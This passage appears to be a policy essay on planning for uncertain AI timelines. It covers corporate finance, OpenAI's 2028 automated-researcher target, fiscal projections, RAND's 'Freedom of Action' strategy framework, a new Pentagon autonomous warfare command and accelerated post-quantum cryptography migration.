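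Falling share prices can still slow AI development. After a 25% fall, a company has to sell a third more new shares to raise the same amount, and a company with large fixed commitments may be unable to wait for a better price. If several AI companies cut their chip orders at once, experiments would slow and the interval might get longer, even without a change in policy. A planner who expects a takeoff in 2027 should therefore allow for a financial crisis that delays it.

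### OpenAI's date of March 2028

OpenAI announced in September's *Research acceleration* that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A firm that bought the six-year machine in December 2026 would have received only one of its six payments by then.

OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is a target rather than a forecast, and the company has reasons to choose an exciting one. It reached its goal of a "research intern", but Todd found that AI company leaders' predictions tend to come true late. If OpenAI's date slips too, the automated researcher could arrive in 2029 or later, though Kokotajlo and Lifland's group expects something comparable sooner.

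The date is more useful as a time to review plans. A company could schedule its large contracts to come up for renewal in the spring of 2028 and decide now how it would respond to OpenAI's progress by then. If OpenAI has met its target, the company might stop hiring for jobs that AI is about to take over, and if the target still looks years away, it could sign longer leases. Writing these decisions down in advance also makes it harder for managers to explain away the outcome.

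### Budgets and pensions

Governments publish some of the longest plans. The US Congressional Budget Office projects the federal budget ten years ahead in detail and about 30 years ahead in outline. The trustees of Social Security, the public pension system, look 75 years ahead. These projections normally assume productivity will grow at roughly its historical rate.

An AI boom could help or hurt a government's finances, depending on whether growth or interest rates rise first. Take a government whose debt equals its GDP and whose taxes cover all its spending except interest. If AI raises real interest rates to 5% while growth is still 2%, the debt reaches 116% of GDP in five years. If growth jumps to 10% while the government is still paying 3% on its old bonds, the debt falls to 72% of GDP over the same period.

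The second case can't last, because the government has to replace old bonds as they mature. In Chow and colleagues' formula with θ at 1 and ρ at 1%, the interest rate is always one percentage point above the growth rate. Debt at the new rates grows slightly faster than the economy, even if the economy grows 30% a year. The government gains only on what it borrowed before the boom, which is a good reason to borrow long-term now.

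Tax revenue could shrink even as the country gets richer. Social Security depends mainly on a 12.4% tax on wages up to a limit. If wages fell from 60% of national income to 40%, national income would have to grow by half to keep the revenue from that tax unchanged. Pensions could also become more expensive if AI cured major diseases and people lived longer. At a real interest rate of 3%, paying someone a pension for 30 years costs about a third more than paying it for 20.

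A single central projection hides the differences between possible outcomes, so a budget office could publish separate projections for ordinary growth, a boom that raises wages, and a boom that doesn't. Legislators could then favor rules that adjust automatically. Several European countries already raise the retirement age as life expectancy rises, and a parliament could similarly have taxes on non-wage income rise if wages fell as a share of national income. Such a rule would have no effect if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, so passing it early would have little downside.

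### RAND's "Freedom of Action"

According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND proposes that the United States should build and preserve the ability to act, because it can't yet tell which strategy for superintelligence is right. The choice of strategy depends on five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for going faster improves |
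| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Build and deploy it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperative limits | Only coercion could hold AI back |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms |
| Can controls stop a rival's AI programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press ahead |

RAND describes seven possible strategies, ranging from letting markets race ahead to a verified global halt. The most desperate is to build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive. The best choice depends on five yes-or-no questions, which have 32 possible combinations of answers, so a government that committed to one strategy today would probably regret it.

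RAND favours spending money now on things that several strategies need, including tools to see what AI companies and other countries can do, methods for verifying agreements, emergency plans, and security agencies that can use AI well. Each can be worth paying for even if it is unlikely to be needed. For example, a verification system that costs 2 units and would make possible an agreement worth 50 units is worth building if its chance of success is above 4%.

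Earlier RAND work supports a similar conclusion. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, look for "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking whatever happens. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that a more resilient AI industry would reduce the temptation to fight over who gets AGI first, just as having nuclear forces that could survive a first strike gave a country less reason to fire early during the Cold War.

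RAND's approach makes it easy to overlook the drawbacks of keeping every option open. Some options damage others. If the United States built the means to destroy foreign AI programmes, China might be less willing to agree to a joint halt. Options also expire, since a treaty on verified limits is much less useful once a rival has a superintelligence. And officials who dislike hard choices could call any delay "preserving freedom of action". The strategy needs deadlines for choosing among the options, or the government could spend a great deal while only postponing a decision.

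Clark thinks current American policy is close to the acceleration strategy, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. His own company, Anthropic, would benefit from some of the spending he wants.

### A new command in ten months

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Ten months is fast for a new military command, but if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow fivefold in that time.

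Much of what the command needs, such as trained staff, test ranges, secure communications and clear rules on who may order an attack, won't become outdated as quickly as drones and their software might. Suppose the command wants 10,000 drones over five years. One order would probably get the lowest price, but five yearly orders of 2,000 would let it change the design each year. If the single order saves 15% but the last three years' drones turn out to be useless, the command has wasted 60% of what it spent. Smaller orders are riskier if war comes early, because factories need large, steady orders to expand. The command could pay manufacturers to keep spare capacity and decide later what to build with it.

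### Replacing the world's encryption

The move to post-quantum cryptography is the clearest current test of a long schedule. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so governments want everyone to switch to methods based on different problems. Ivezic (2026) counts 162 official dates in 24 jurisdictions and notes that regulators keep moving them earlier (*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*). For the United States, *PQC Migration* (The Quantum Space, 2026) describes a finalised roadmap from the standards agency NIST and a 2030 deadline. NIST has published guidance to help federal agencies finish by 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

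Those schedules came under pressure within weeks. On 3 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies wanted organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. AI developers had privately told the US National Security Agency about discoveries that affect current encryption. The agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the switch ahead of a 1 January deadline. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat. Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, pointed organisations to the timelines it had already published.

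Starting early would have been right even if no AI had ever studied cryptography. Under a common rule of thumb, the lead time for switching encryption is the time the switch takes plus the time the data must stay secret. If a hospital needs four years to switch and its records must stay private for ten, it has to start 14 years before anyone can break the old encryption, because a thief can copy the records now and read them later. If that attack becomes possible in 2040, the hospital should start in 2026.

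To prepare for a much earlier attack, an agency needs to protect its most sensitive systems first, as NIST's guidance recommends. Suppose it spreads the work evenly over four years and the attack comes after one, when it has protected a quarter of its systems. If that quarter holds 80% of its important secrets, the agency already has most of the benefit. It loses nothing by working in this order if the attack never comes.

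But the new methods might fail too. On 30 November, Anthropic published results by an internal Claude model, including a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, the type of mathematics behind the main replacements. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack doesn't break the American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep switching to the new methods. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

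Discoveries about the old encryption are a reason to replace it quickly, but the new encryption may have weaknesses too, so it is risky to depend on any single replacement. Otto concludes that readiness now means agility, the ability to change algorithms again without rebuilding everything. If replacing the encryption in a system costs 100, making it easy to change might add 20 at first and cut the cost of the next change to 10. The extra spending pays for itself if the chance of needing another change is above 22%, and an agency that expects AI to keep finding weaknesses should probably estimate a higher chance than that.
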